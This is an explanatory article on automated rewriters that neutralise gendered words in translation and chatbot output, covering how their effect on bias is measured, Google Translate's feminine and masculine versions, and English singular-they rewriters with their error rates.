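# Do Automated Local Rewrites Reduce Bias in Model Outputs?

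## What a local rewrite is, and how its effect on bias is measured

A local rewrite is an automatic edit that replaces particular words or changes their form, and should leave the rest of the text, and its meaning, unchanged. In an example from *They, Them, Theirs* (2021), by Sun, Webster and colleagues, "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". The program or model that makes such edits is called a rewriter, and it usually runs on text that another system, such as a translation program or a chatbot, has produced.

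People build rewriters because systems that learn from large bodies of text also learn who tends to do what in those texts. These systems write "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses even when nothing in the input gives their gender. Bias that is visible in the words of an output is called surface bias, and a rewriter can remove it by changing those words. Surface bias comes from an association, which is a learned statistical link inside the model between a gender and something else, such as an occupation or a trait. It is much harder to determine whether changing the words affects the association.

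Gender-neutral forms, such as "they" and "firefighter", leave a person's gender unmarked. German writers also use gender-inclusive forms such as "Leiter\*in" (leader), where the asterisk joins a masculine stem to a feminine ending so that the word visibly covers all genders. Gender-fair language includes both kinds of form. They often replace the masculine generic, a masculine word used for a mixed group or for a person of unknown gender.

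Nearly all the evidence on local rewrites concerns gender. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) sorted the existing studies by type of bias and listed four rewriting studies on gender and none on race, religion or sexuality. Results about "he" and "she" may not carry over to those other types of bias.

### Output, training data and prompt

The most direct option is to rewrite the output. After the translator or chatbot produces its text, the rewriter edits it, and the user sees only the edited version. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* and found 51 that proposed a remedy for bias, ten of which used this kind of rewriter. The method works even on a commercial system whose internals only the company can access. But it doesn't change the system, which produces its next output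 from the same learned statistics.

Developers can also rewrite the data before training. In counterfactual data augmentation, they copy sentences and swap the gendered words, so that "he is a doctor" becomes "she is a doctor" in the copy. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, distinguishes a two-sided version, which keeps the originals alongside the copies, from a one-sided version, which trains on the copies alone. These edits can change the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), but only through the training that follows. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* that this training takes time and computing power. Blind swapping also produces sentences like "he gave birth".

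The remaining place to make a rewrite is the prompt, the text a user gives the model to work from. Editing it changes neither the parameters nor the finished text, and the results are hard to predict. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that swapping one gender-neutral term for another reversed the gender balance in one image model and barely changed it in another. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men more than 90% of the time for "a human being" and "an individual", but 72.5% of its figures for "someone" looked female. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew men less than 15% of the time for every wording. Text models may well do better, since a sentence can mention a person without describing their appearance, but a neutral prompt does not guarantee a neutral answer.

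### How languages differ

How much a rewriter has to change depends on the language. Turkish "o" and Finnish "hän" cover both "he" and "she", so *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) classes these languages as genderless. English marks gender mainly on pronouns and a few nouns like "fireman". An English rewriter therefore has few words to change, but it must still preserve agreement, the matching of one word's form to another's. In the opening example, "grows" has to become "grow" because its subject is now "they", while "is" stays because its subject is "dream".

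German, French, Italian, Arabic and Hindi have grammatical gender, which means that articles, adjectives or verbs must match the gender of the noun. In Italian, both the article and the noun change between "il bibliotecario" (a male librarian) and "la bibliotecaria" (a female one). Mohammadi et al. (2025) note in *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* that Italian verbs and adjectives also mark gender. A French speaker who is happy is "heureux" or "heureuse", while the English "I am happy" doesn't show the speaker's gender. Arabic adjectives and verbs also vary by gender, and in Hindi the verb alone can reveal the speaker's gender. A rewriter for these languages that changes a noun but misses its adjective produces a grammatical error, and quite possibly a sentence that mixes masculine and feminine forms.

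These differences are also why so much of the research concerns translation. In February 2025 Savoldi and colleagues had Google Translate and DeepL translate two short Finnish statements into English, one that someone is a doctor and one that someone is a nurse. Both statements used "hän", a pronoun that doesn't specify gender. Both systems returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Their only basis for choosing a gender was its association with the occupation. An English translation can avoid the choice by using "they". This is often harder in Spanish and French, where the word for an occupation usually has to take a masculine or feminine form or article.

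A model can fill the gap with a masculine default as well as with stereotypes. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested fifteen systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on translating sentences about occupations out of Basque, which has no grammatical gender. Every system favoured masculine forms. Housekeeper exceeded its expected share of masculine forms by more than any other occupation, although 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour statistics are women and a stereotype would have produced feminine forms. This matters for measurement because the default and a stereotype can push the same translation toward different genders.

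### Closeness to a reference text

The usual score for a rewriter is word error rate (WER). A person writes the correct version of each sentence, the reference, and the score counts the word edits needed to turn the rewriter's output into it:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words to substitute, D the number to delete, I the number to insert, and N the number of words in the reference. The reference "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up" has 11 words. The unedited source differs from it in four words ("His", "fireman", "he", "grows"), so its WER is 4/11, or 36%. A crude find-and-replace that fixes the pronouns and the noun but leaves "they grows" differs in one word, so its WER is 1/11, or 9%.

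A low WER is easier to reach than it sounds, because long stretches of ordinary text need no change. On the 500 test sentences of Sun and colleagues, leaving every sentence unchanged gave a WER of 12.40%, while their rewriters got under 1%.

WER measures how closely a rewrite matches a reference text and does not measure bias. "Their dream is to be a fireman when they grow up" also scores 9%, the same as the version with "they grows", even though "they grows" is a grammatical slip and "fireman" is the word the rewriter was supposed to remove. WER also penalizes acceptable neutral sentences that differ from the reference.

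### Yardsticks for bias

**Assumed gender.** The simplest check on surface bias is to take sources that give no gender and count how often the output supplies one. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, did this with 4,236 Korean sentences of the type "S/he is [a nurse]" or "S/he is [kind]". For each set of sentences they computed the shares that came out feminine (p_w), masculine (p_m) and neutral (p_n), and combined them:

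P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

P is 1 if every output is neutral, 0.5 if the outputs are split evenly between "he" and "she", and 0 if they all have the same gender. Google Translate made about 20% of the informal sentences feminine and none neutral, which gives a P of 0.40.

A system that calls every nurse "she" and every doctor "he" scores 0.5 if there are equal numbers of each, the same as a system that picks pronouns by coin toss. Measuring bias therefore also requires checking who gets which pronoun. Cho and colleagues themselves warn that more feminine outputs may reflect a stereotype rather than a reduction in bias.

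*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test that measures the stereotype gap in translations. It consists of 3,888 English sentences, most with two people named by occupation and a pronoun that shows the gender of one of them, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Here the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation should say "la doctora". Masculine and feminine cases are almost equal in number (1,826 and 1,822, plus 240 neutral ones), and so are sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. After the sentences are translated, an alignment program matches each English occupation to its counterpart in the translation, and the counterpart's gender is read from its form or its article. Human annotators agreed with the automatic result 87% of the time on average.

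Besides accuracy, WinoMT has two gap scores. ΔG is the difference in F1 score between masculine and feminine cases, and ΔS is the difference in F1 score between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical ones. For feminine cases, for example, F1 combines the share of those cases that a system gets right with the share of its feminine outputs that are correct.

The 2019 results are too old to guide a judgment of any current product, but they show why both gaps are necessary. Microsoft Translator into German had a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2, so it treated men and women equally well overall but relied heavily on stereotypes. SYSTRAN, another commercial translator, showed the reverse in Arabic, with a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of only 5.3. A system that makes nearly everyone masculine has little room to stereotype. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, since *HALF* (2025), a later set of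 fairness tests, uses ΔG for the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, tested TowerInstruct, a fairly small language model specialised for translation, on WinoMT from English into Italian. It got 75.9% of the stereotypical sentences right and 49.7% of the counter-stereotypical ones. Under a stricter criterion, which requires a model to translate both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence correctly, it succeeded on 36.7% of pairs. Many of its correct answers were therefore probably correct because the pronoun happened to match the model's default.

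Manna and colleagues used a local rewrite to measure which gender the models default to. They replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they", adjusted the verbs, and had the models translate the sentences again. With no gender left in the source, 75.2% of the gendered forms in TowerInstruct's output were masculine, compared with 85.3% for Llama 2, the general model TowerInstruct was built from.

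Neither score suits a rewriter that produces gender-neutral forms. WinoMT's accuracy counts an output with no detectable gender as an error. This is defensible when the source contains "her", because a neutral translation omits the gender, but it also means that a rewriter scores lower the more outputs it neutralises. The measure of the default excludes neutral outputs, so a rewriter that made nine outputs in ten neutral and left the tenth masculine would score 100% masculine.

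WinoMT also has limits. Stanovsky and colleagues call it a proxy made of artificial sentences and say it is probably easy to overfit. Savoldi and colleagues add that some of its supposedly clear sentences can be read in more than one way.

**Readers' ratings.** People ultimately have to judge whether a rewritten sentence is fair, or even readable, but researchers do not often ask them. Of the 133 papers in Savoldi and colleagues' review, 40 used human evaluation. In 27 of these, the evaluators, often linguists, checked a system's output, and only 12 surveyed the groups whom the wording might affect.

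Some competition organisers now use a language model to rate rewrites. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a competition in which a model, with spot checks by human experts, scored rewrites separately for removal of gender assumptions, neutral wording and quality. The final mark was the average of the three. Separate scores are useful, but averaging them can hide a serious weakness. A rewrite that scores 95, 95 and 50 averages 80, even if the 50 is for very badly written sentences.

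**Tests of association** examine the probabilities a model assigns to text, rather than the text it produces. A tester might compare the probabilities of "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", or use a ready-made collection of such comparisons, such as StereoSet. A StereoSet score of 50 means no bias, because the model then assigns the stereotypical option the higher probability half the time. Older tests make similar comparisons using word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

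The same approach can measure the effect of rewriting a prompt. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports that gender-inclusive wording made a German model more likely to use feminine and neutral words in the sentence that followed, but the model still strongly favoured masculine words, whatever inclusive wording came before.

Sheng and colleagues found that most studies of bias in generated text rely on a single proxy measure, and they recommend using several. Suppose a system translates a gender-neutral Finnish sentence as "The nurse said she was tired", and the reference translation is "The nurse said they were tired". The original output has a word error rate (WER) of 33%, because two of its six words differ from the reference. A rewriter that changes "she" to "he" leaves the WER at 33% and still assumes a gender, although across a thousand such sentences these edits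 could even out the number of men and women. A rewriter that changes "she was" to "they were" reduces the WER to zero and removes the assumed gender. However, a reader may wonder whether "they" refers to the patients, and the translation system itself is unchanged, so it will still produce "she" for the next such sentence.

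## Google Translate: showing a feminine and a masculine version

For some sentences, like the Finnish one about the nurse, Google Translate shows two translations, one with "she" and one with "he", and lets the user choose. Kuczmarski (2018) announced the feature that December in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*. The feature covered single words such as "surgeon" from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. Users who typed "o bir doktor" on the website had previously seen only "he is a doctor", and now saw "she is a doctor" as well.

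Google switched the feature to local rewrites in 2020 because its original method, which had the translator produce two separate translations, failed too often.

### Two separate translations (2018)

*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the three steps of the first method. The first step was to detect gender-neutral queries. Turkish speakers often leave the pronoun out, so a list of neutral pronouns was not enough. For example, "Biliyor mu?" contains no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google's engineers therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated as neutral or not. Johnson estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous and so eligible for two translations.

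The system then translated each eligible query twice. To train the model, the engineers had divided their data into sentences with feminine words, masculine words or neither, and had put a marker for the desired gender in front of the source sentence. The model translated the Turkish sentence about the doctor as "She is a doctor" with the feminine marker and "He is a doctor" with the masculine one. Without a marker, it gave its default translation.

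Finally, the system checked that each version had the correct gender and that the two versions differed in no other way. If a pair failed, the user saw only the default translation.

The system rejected many good pairs because their wording differed. The model produced the two translations independently, after learning them from different sentences, so it might write "She is a good doctor" and "He's a fine doctor", which are both correct. But a looser check could have let through pairs in which the woman was "good" and the man "excellent". Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reports that the method failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible queries. The method also needed a new classifier and a lot of new data for every source language.

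### One translation and a rewrite (2020)

The replacement translates the query once, as usual. For example, the Finnish "Hän on lääkäri" might come out as "He is a doctor". The system detects that a gender-neutral source has produced a gendered translation and passes the translation to a rewriter, which changes it to "She is a doctor". A final check confirms that only the gender differs, and the user sees both versions. Because the second version is a rewrite of the first, the rest of the wording should match unless the rewriter makes a mistake.

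The new method doesn't need the neutrality classifier when translating from gender-neutral languages into English. Finnish pronouns never give a person's gender, so "he" or "she" in the English strongly suggests that the translator added it. But the Finnish sentence may have mentioned a brother or a mother. Johnson does not explain how the system recognises those cases, which also matters for later work that uses GPT-4 as the rewriter for the same languages.

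To train the rewriter, Google's engineers needed millions of pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. No such collection was readily available, so they made one from ordinary English text by swapping the pronouns automatically. Some swaps have more than one possible result: "her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers". The program therefore generated all the candidates. "Her boss thanked her", for example, gives four:

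- His boss thanked him.
- His boss thanked his.
- Him boss thanked him.
- Him boss thanked his.

A language model trained on millions of English sentences then picked the best candidate, which here is the first. A syntactic parser could also have made the choice by identifying the grammatical role of each "her", but a parser needs hand-labelled training data for each language, while a language model can learn from plain text.

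The engineers used the pairs in both directions, added variants with different punctuation and capitalization, and trained a small one-layer neural network on the resulting data. The network produces the requested masculine or feminine rewrite 99% of the time.

The new method covered translation into English from Finnish, Hungarian, Persian and Turkish. At the same time, Google launched the feature for English to Spanish, its most popular language pair, but with the three-step method from 2018. A Spanish rewriter would have had to change articles, nouns and adjectives as well as pronouns.

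### What "bias reduction" counts

Johnson defines bias as making a gender choice in the translation that the source leaves open. Bias reduction is the relative fall in the share of translations that do this:

bias reduction = (b_old − b_new) / b_old

Bias reduction here means the relative fall in the share of biased translations, so a drop from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% reduction, although nearly half the translations still assume a gender. The rewriting method reduced bias by at least 90% in translations from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. For Turkish, the 2018 method reduced it by 60% and the rewriting method by 95%. If 90% of translations were biased at the start, the 2018 method would leave 36% biased and the rewriting method 4.5%. Johnson does not give the actual starting rates or describe the test sentences.

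If showing both versions counts as making no gender choice, as it presumably does, bias reduction doesn't depend on how often the system originally gave a single gendered translation. If the system now shows both versions for 60 of every 100 queries that used to get a single gendered translation, bias reduction is 60%, however common such queries are. The Turkish figure of 60% is also about what one would expect from a method that missed up to 40% of eligible queries. The metric therefore mostly measures how often the second version appears. Precision accounts for the opposite mistake, showing two versions when the system should not. It averages 97%, so about three in every 100 displayed pairs are wrong.

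The translator's default does not affect the score. A translator that makes every doctor "he" and every nurse "she" can still reach 100% if the system adds the other version each time. The default matters much to users only when the second version is missing.

### The default underneath

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested which pronoun Google Translate chose by default when translating from Hungarian. They ran the test in April 2020, the month Google announced the feature for that language. They put 742 occupations into sentences like "ő egy orvos" ("he/she is a doctor") and used Translate's document function, which returned only one pronoun per sentence. They counted a pronoun as wrong if, according to the Hungarian census, most people in the occupation were of the other gender.

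The pronoun was wrong for 35% of occupations, and 77% of those errors were "he" for occupations in which the census showed that most workers were women. Translate gave "he" for 67% of majority-female occupations and "she" for only 14% of majority-male ones. The results were this lopsided even though comparing pronouns with the census is a more forgiving standard than Google's. It counts "he" for an engineer as correct if most engineers are men, even though the source gives no gender.

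Farkas and Németh also scored how bad each choice was:

B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

E_t is the percentage of workers the chosen pronoun leaves out, and E_o is the smallest percentage any single pronoun could leave out. Women make up 73% of Hungarian statisticians, so "she" would leave out 27%. Translate chose "he", which leaves out 73%, so the result is (73 − 27) / 27, or 1.7.

The default pronoun seems to match opinion more closely than employment. A survey asked 1,000 Hungarians how masculine or feminine they considered 100 of the occupations. Translate's pronoun differed from the respondents' view for 20% of them, compared with 30% for the census. Capitalizing the first letter of the sentence or leaving out an article could also change the pronoun.

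These figures are out of date, but more recent audits have found similar results. Zahraei and Emami tested sentences that mention a man and a woman and then use a neutral pronoun, as in the Turkish for "Sally and Adam are rivals. He/she runs faster." Where a stereotype could influence the choice, Google Translate wrote "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. The ratio of "he" to "she" was almost six to one in sentences about leadership and still nearly three to one in sentences about traits traditionally associated with women, which suggests that the masculine default is stronger than the stereotypes. Where the context made the correct pronoun clear, Translate used "he" in 85% of sentences, although the correct answers were split almost evenly.

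As a remedy, Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned an open translation model to write "one" when the gender is unknown. On their test set, it chose a neutral pronoun in 93% of the sentences that invited a stereotype. However, general translation quality fell slightly, and some of the English was stiff ("One runs faster"). Google's rewriter avoids these drawbacks but doesn't change the translator's default.

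Mohammadi et al. found that Google Translate turned 91 of 157 gender-neutral English words into masculine Italian forms and 32 into feminine ones. The feature that shows both forms has covered single words in this language pair since 2018, so a user of the website may see both for some of these words. Anyone who takes only one form per word gets roughly three masculine forms for every feminine one.

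### What falls outside the feature

As of June 2026, Google Translate offers feminine and masculine versions of single words in "several languages" and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The text has to mention a person in a gender-neutral way. According to Google's help page, *Get gendered translations*, users may also see a message that gender-specific translations "are limited", meaning Translate may be showing only one of several possible genders. An older version of the page mentioned only browsers. Google has since removed that line, so the feature may now work in the apps too.

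Google Translate may not show both versions for a language pair even if it does so when each language is paired with English. The 2020 launch included Hungarian to English and English to Spanish, but when Rózsavári (2026), in *La representación de género en la traducción automática*, used it to translate Hungarian sentences into Spanish, it gave a single version each time. Of 50 occupations traditionally associated with men, all but fashion designer came out masculine. Of 24 associated with women, 22 came out feminine, although five of the Hungarian words contained "-nő" (woman), which indicated the gender. Rózsavári does not say when the tests were done.

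Google's feature may also handle long sentences poorly. Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias* reports that it works on simple sentences such as "I am a doctor" but seems to fail when the ambiguous word is deep inside a longer one. The report comes from the developer of a competing rewriter, who had not done a systematic comparison, so it is weak evidence of how often the feature fails. The developer's point about the labels is stronger. If the source is "How do you like your new doctor?", a user who cannot read the translation doesn't know whether "feminine" refers to the doctor or to the person being asked. And if a sentence has two people of unknown gender, there are four possible combinations, and Google's two versions can cover only two of them.

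For people who are neither "he" nor "she", both translations are wrong. Google left non-binary gender for later in both of its 2018 announcements, and the current help page describes only feminine and masculine versions. Google's definition of bias would also allow a neutral translation such as "They are a doctor", because it doesn't choose a gender, and some English rewriters produce such sentences. But a system that shows "he" and "she" gets the same score as one that writes "they", so the metric gives no incentive to add the neutral form.

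The definition also excludes errors in which the source gives a gender and the translation loses it. The German phrase "vier Historikerinnen und Historiker" means four historians, female and male. Kayser-Bril, in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, found that Google Translate translated it into Spanish as "cuatro historiadores", which drops the explicit mention of women. Rózsavári got a similar result from a Hungarian phrase for male and female judges, which became "los jueces".

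*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) tested this kind of error more systematically, with 288 German sentences that all state the person's gender. Google Translate was the weakest of six systems overall. It preserved the gender in 66.8% of the sentences into Spanish and 42.7% into Russian, while GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, preserved it in 95.8% and 55.4%. The real figures may be somewhat higher, because the evaluation program sometimes failed to match the German word with its translation and counted the case as an error. A feature that responds only to gender-neutral sources can't correct any of these mistakes, because the German sentences already state the gender.

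### Since the move to Gemini

In December 2025 Google began using its Gemini language models for text in Translate. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) describes a launch in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages, with better handling of idioms and slang. Two months later, Google added alternative translations with explanations of when to use each, as described in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026). Users can also ask follow-up questions about their own situation.

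Neither announcement mentions gender. The help page shows that Google Translate kept the two-version feature after the change, but not whether the 2020 rewriter still produces the second version or whether the old bias-reduction figures still hold. The audits don't show this either, because those by Zahraei and Emami and by Kappl came out before the change, and Rózsavári's covered a language pair that was not part of the announced launch.

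Results for other language models suggest that the switch alone will not remove the masculine default. In Zahraei and Emami's test, GPT-4 used "they" more often than Google Translate did, but it still wrote "he" in 60% of the sentences that invited a stereotype and "she" in 22%. *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (Oprea, 2025) compared the two systems on 175 sentences and five target languages. ChatGPT offered alternative genders more often, but its main translations favoured masculine forms about as much as Google's did. Newer models also favoured masculine forms in the Basque tests, so it would be surprising if Gemini were free of the problem.

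### The work of obtaining a feminine form

When Google Translate gives no feminine version, someone has to spend time writing one. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured that time by asking 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students to correct Google Translate's output from English, in sets of 250 sentences. Participants edited every translation into both a feminine and a masculine version, with different people editing the two versions and each person doing equal amounts of both. Differences in skill or familiarity should therefore not explain the gap in editing time between the feminine and masculine versions.

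| Target language, source and editors | Time, feminine (h:min) | Time, masculine (h:min) | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender given in source, professionals | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, ambiguous first-person sentences from talks, professionals | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, ambiguous sentences from biographies, professionals | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
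| Spanish, ambiguous sentences from biographies, professionals | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, ambiguous sentences from biographies, professionals | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, ambiguous sentences from biographies, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. The amount of editing differed even more. Savoldi and colleagues measured it with HTER, which is like word error rate but uses the person's corrected version as the reference. HTER averaged 12.74 for feminine versions and 3.98 for masculine ones, a ratio of 3.2, although the paper's introduction gives the ratio as four.

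The gap is smallest where the English source specifies the gender, but even there the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students' gap is among the largest, probably because they changed little besides the gendered words, while the professionals also made other improvements to both versions.

The difference in time is about 19 seconds per sentence, which is roughly what a correct feminine version could save a person who wants one, if it matched the masculine version in everything but gender. The saving would be smaller for ordinary text, because every sentence in the study contained at least one word that needed a gender. The study covers only one translation system and only feminine and masculine forms, so it doesn't show how much work a neutral version takes.

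Automatic scores were a poor guide to this effort. Savoldi and colleagues compared the gender gap in editing with the gap in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a reference. The correlation was −0.19 for the amount of editing and −0.18 for time. Both correlations are weak, though the negative sign is expected because a high BLEU score is good and a high editing score is bad.

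They also estimated who would pay for the extra work on the three professional Italian sets. If the price rose with the amount of editing, a client would pay €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones. The gap depends on the pricing scheme, which moves to a higher rate once HTER reaches 10. Under a flat rate per word, both would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra editing unpaid.

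## English: replacing he and she with singular they

Google Translate shows two versions because each one specifies a gender. A rewriter that uses singular "they" needs only one version, which also fits people who are neither men nor women. English seems well suited to this approach because a rewriter has few words to change, but a program that simply finds and replaces words makes a lot of grammatical errors.

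### Why find-and-replace fails

Several gendered English words have more than one neutral counterpart. Sun and colleagues give the example of "her", which becomes "their" in "This is her pen" and "them" in "This pen belongs to her". "His" usually becomes "their", but in "The blue one is his" it becomes "theirs". "He's" can be short for "he is" or "he has", so "he's tired" becomes "they're tired", while "he's eaten lunch" becomes "they've eaten lunch".

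A rewriter must also change the form of verbs whose subject was "he" or "she" (in the past tense, only "was" changes), so it has to identify each verb's subject. A parser can usually do this, but it is more likely to make a mistake when the verb is far from its subject. For example, "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" should become "They sing in the shower and dance in the dark", but the rule-based program of Sun and colleagues corrected "sings" and left "dances" unchanged.

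### Word lists, a parser and GPT-2

Two teams published rewriters in 2021 that replace "he" and "she" with singular "they". Both trained a neural network on sentence pairs that a program had made from ordinary text, much as Google had done for its English rewriter.

Sun and colleagues' program uses search patterns to replace "he" and "she" with "they", and to replace a short list of nouns, such as "policewoman" with "police officer" and "mankind" with "humanity". A parser finds the verbs whose subject was "he" or "she", and rules make them plural. For words like "her", the program, like Google's, uses a language model to choose among candidate sentences. It uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and keeps the sentence with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose words the model predicts best.

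For training data, the team started with 100 million sentences from Wikipedia. To get sentences about one person, they kept the 15 million that contained either feminine or masculine pronouns but not both. The filter is rough, since "She told her sister that she had won" would pass. The program then wrote a neutral version of each sentence.

The team also added two other kinds of training pair. The first kind, which made up 30% of the training set, had the same sentence without gendered words on both sides, which taught the network to leave such text alone. For the second kind, the team swapped the gender in the original sentence and kept the same neutral version.

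The network does the whole job in one step, without a separate parser or language model. It might also be better at handling sentences that the rules don't cover.

The 500 test sentences came equally from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes, with as many feminine as masculine ones. From the 12.40% of the unedited sentences, the rules brought the WER down to 0.63% and the network to 0.99%. For the network, the share of the initial WER removed is:

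(12.40 − 0.99) / 12.40 = 92%

The same calculation gives 95% for the rules. The remaining 8% or 5% includes both missed edits and errors that the rewriter introduced.

Nearly three quarters of the rules' mistakes involved pronouns or verbs, compared with less than half of the network's. Nearly half of the network's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and symbols such as "@". For example, it turned "cost him his job" into "cost them theirjob". The network was trained on clean Wikipedia text and did better on the film quotes and jokes than on the messier material. On grammar alone, it was probably about as good as the rules.

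Both systems were meant to reduce gender bias, but they made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones. This is partly because "her" can become either "them" or "their", and GPT-2 sometimes picked the wrong one. For masculine pronouns, a rewriter can usually choose correctly from the word alone, because "him" and "his" are separate words. The network was at a further disadvantage because about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine. The swapped pairs were supposed to make up for this, but the network still made more mistakes on feminine sentences.

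### Rules plus a grammar checker

*NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) does not use GPT-2. Its program uses a parser to decide between "them" and "their" and between "their" and "theirs", then replaces the pronouns but leaves the verbs unchanged. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, then corrects the resulting errors, such as "they works".

An optional word list, based on European Parliament guidelines, replaces gendered nouns, changing "chairman" to "chairperson" and "freshman" to "first-year student". Some entries are debatable. "Actress" becomes "actor", which is neutral only if readers don't picture a man, and "man and wife" becomes "husband and wife", which still specifies both genders.

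The team ran this program on about 2.26 million Reddit sentences and used the results to train a network with nearly the same design as Sun's. They tested both the program and the network on three sets of sentences for which a linguist had written neutral references by hand. One set, WinoBias+, extends an existing bias test made of artificial sentences, and the other two contain real text.

| Test set | Sentences | WER, unedited | WER, rules | WER, network | Errors, rules | Errors, network |
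|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias+ | 3,167 | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 21 | 0 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 500 | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% | 24 | 8 |
| Reddit | 500 | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% | 43 | 6 |

The network reduced the initial WER by 98.7% on the subtitles and 99.8% on Reddit. Five of its eight errors on the subtitles were in verb agreement. All six errors on Reddit were deleted spaces or unrecognised characters.

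The rules produced a wider range of errors. "He's worked hard" became "They are worked hard" because the program treated "he's" as "he is". "He saw her run fast" became "They saw their run fast" because the parser tagged "run" as a noun. The grammar checker also made changes unrelated to gender, such as changing "Bit pricey" to "A bit pricey", although the team had limited it to grammar corrections.

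A network can do better than the program that produced its training data, probably because the program's mistakes were rare and scattered over millions of sentences, so the network mostly learned the correct pattern. Sun's network did worse than Sun's rules, perhaps because it was trained on Wikipedia and then had to rewrite tweets. The NeuTral network was trained on Reddit, which is closer to its test material. Vanmassenhove and colleagues attribute the difference to the better quality of their rules. They had asked for Sun's test set but had not received it, so the two sets of scores come from different sentences.

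### Attempts to repeat the results

Rarrick, Naik and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) later tried to run both rewriters. Sun's network was not available to them, and they report in *GATE X-E*, a collection of test sentences for translation into English, that they could not reproduce the NeuTral network's results. They don't give their scores or a reason. The problem could lie in the original results or in something minor, such as a missing setting, but the near-perfect figures in the table need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

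Sun's rules performed well on four sets of English translations in which only pronouns gave a gender. Their word error rate (WER) was between 0.53% and 0.65%, close to the original 0.63%. Rarrick and colleagues also counted how many sentences came out exactly right, and found between 94.4% and 96.2%. Roughly one sentence in every 18 to 26 was therefore faulty, so a page of text could easily contain one. This isn't obvious from the low WER, which is based on words rather than sentences.

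The team also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model now long out of date, with five worked examples in the prompt. It got between 96.8% and 98.9% of sentences exactly right, more than the rules did, but had a higher WER on three of the four sets. Its errors often changed things unrelated to gender. It once replaced the name "Jim" with "they", and once dropped the words "I believe". It also turned "She saw her play baseball" into "They saw themselves play baseball", which is grammatical but describes a different event. A rewriter built on a language model therefore needs a check that the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

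### What a low error rate leaves out

Sun and colleagues deliberately left out sentences about several people and warn against using their network on text that hasn't been screened for such sentences. The NeuTral Rewriter accepts them but changes every gendered pronoun, and it cannot change only one person's pronouns. "He gave her his umbrella" becomes "They gave them their umbrella", and the reader can no longer tell who owned it.

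Such a rewrite can still get a perfect score. WinoBias+ includes the sentence "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job". Either the laborer or the editor could have wanted the job, and replacing "she" with "they" adds a third reading in which both did. The WER is zero because the reference also has "they".

Replacing "he" or "she" with singular "they" can cause confusion when a text already contains a plural "they". "She met the neighbours and they liked her" becomes "They met the neighbours and they liked them", which is correct English but very hard to follow. The edit is also difficult to undo, because a rewriter can't easily tell whether "they" means one person or several. For this reason, Rarrick and colleagues didn't test rewrites that started from a neutral sentence.

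Although "they" often replaces a guess about gender in a translation from Finnish, it removes a fact from an English text about a woman known to use "she", and possibly a fact she cares about. Sun and colleagues wanted to let people choose the pronouns that software uses for them, and they say that a system should not try to infer anyone's pronouns. Their rewriter, however, cannot identify whose pronouns it is changing. One of the worked examples in the GPT-3.5 prompt replaces the pronoun of a real person, the film director Satoshi Kon, with "their".

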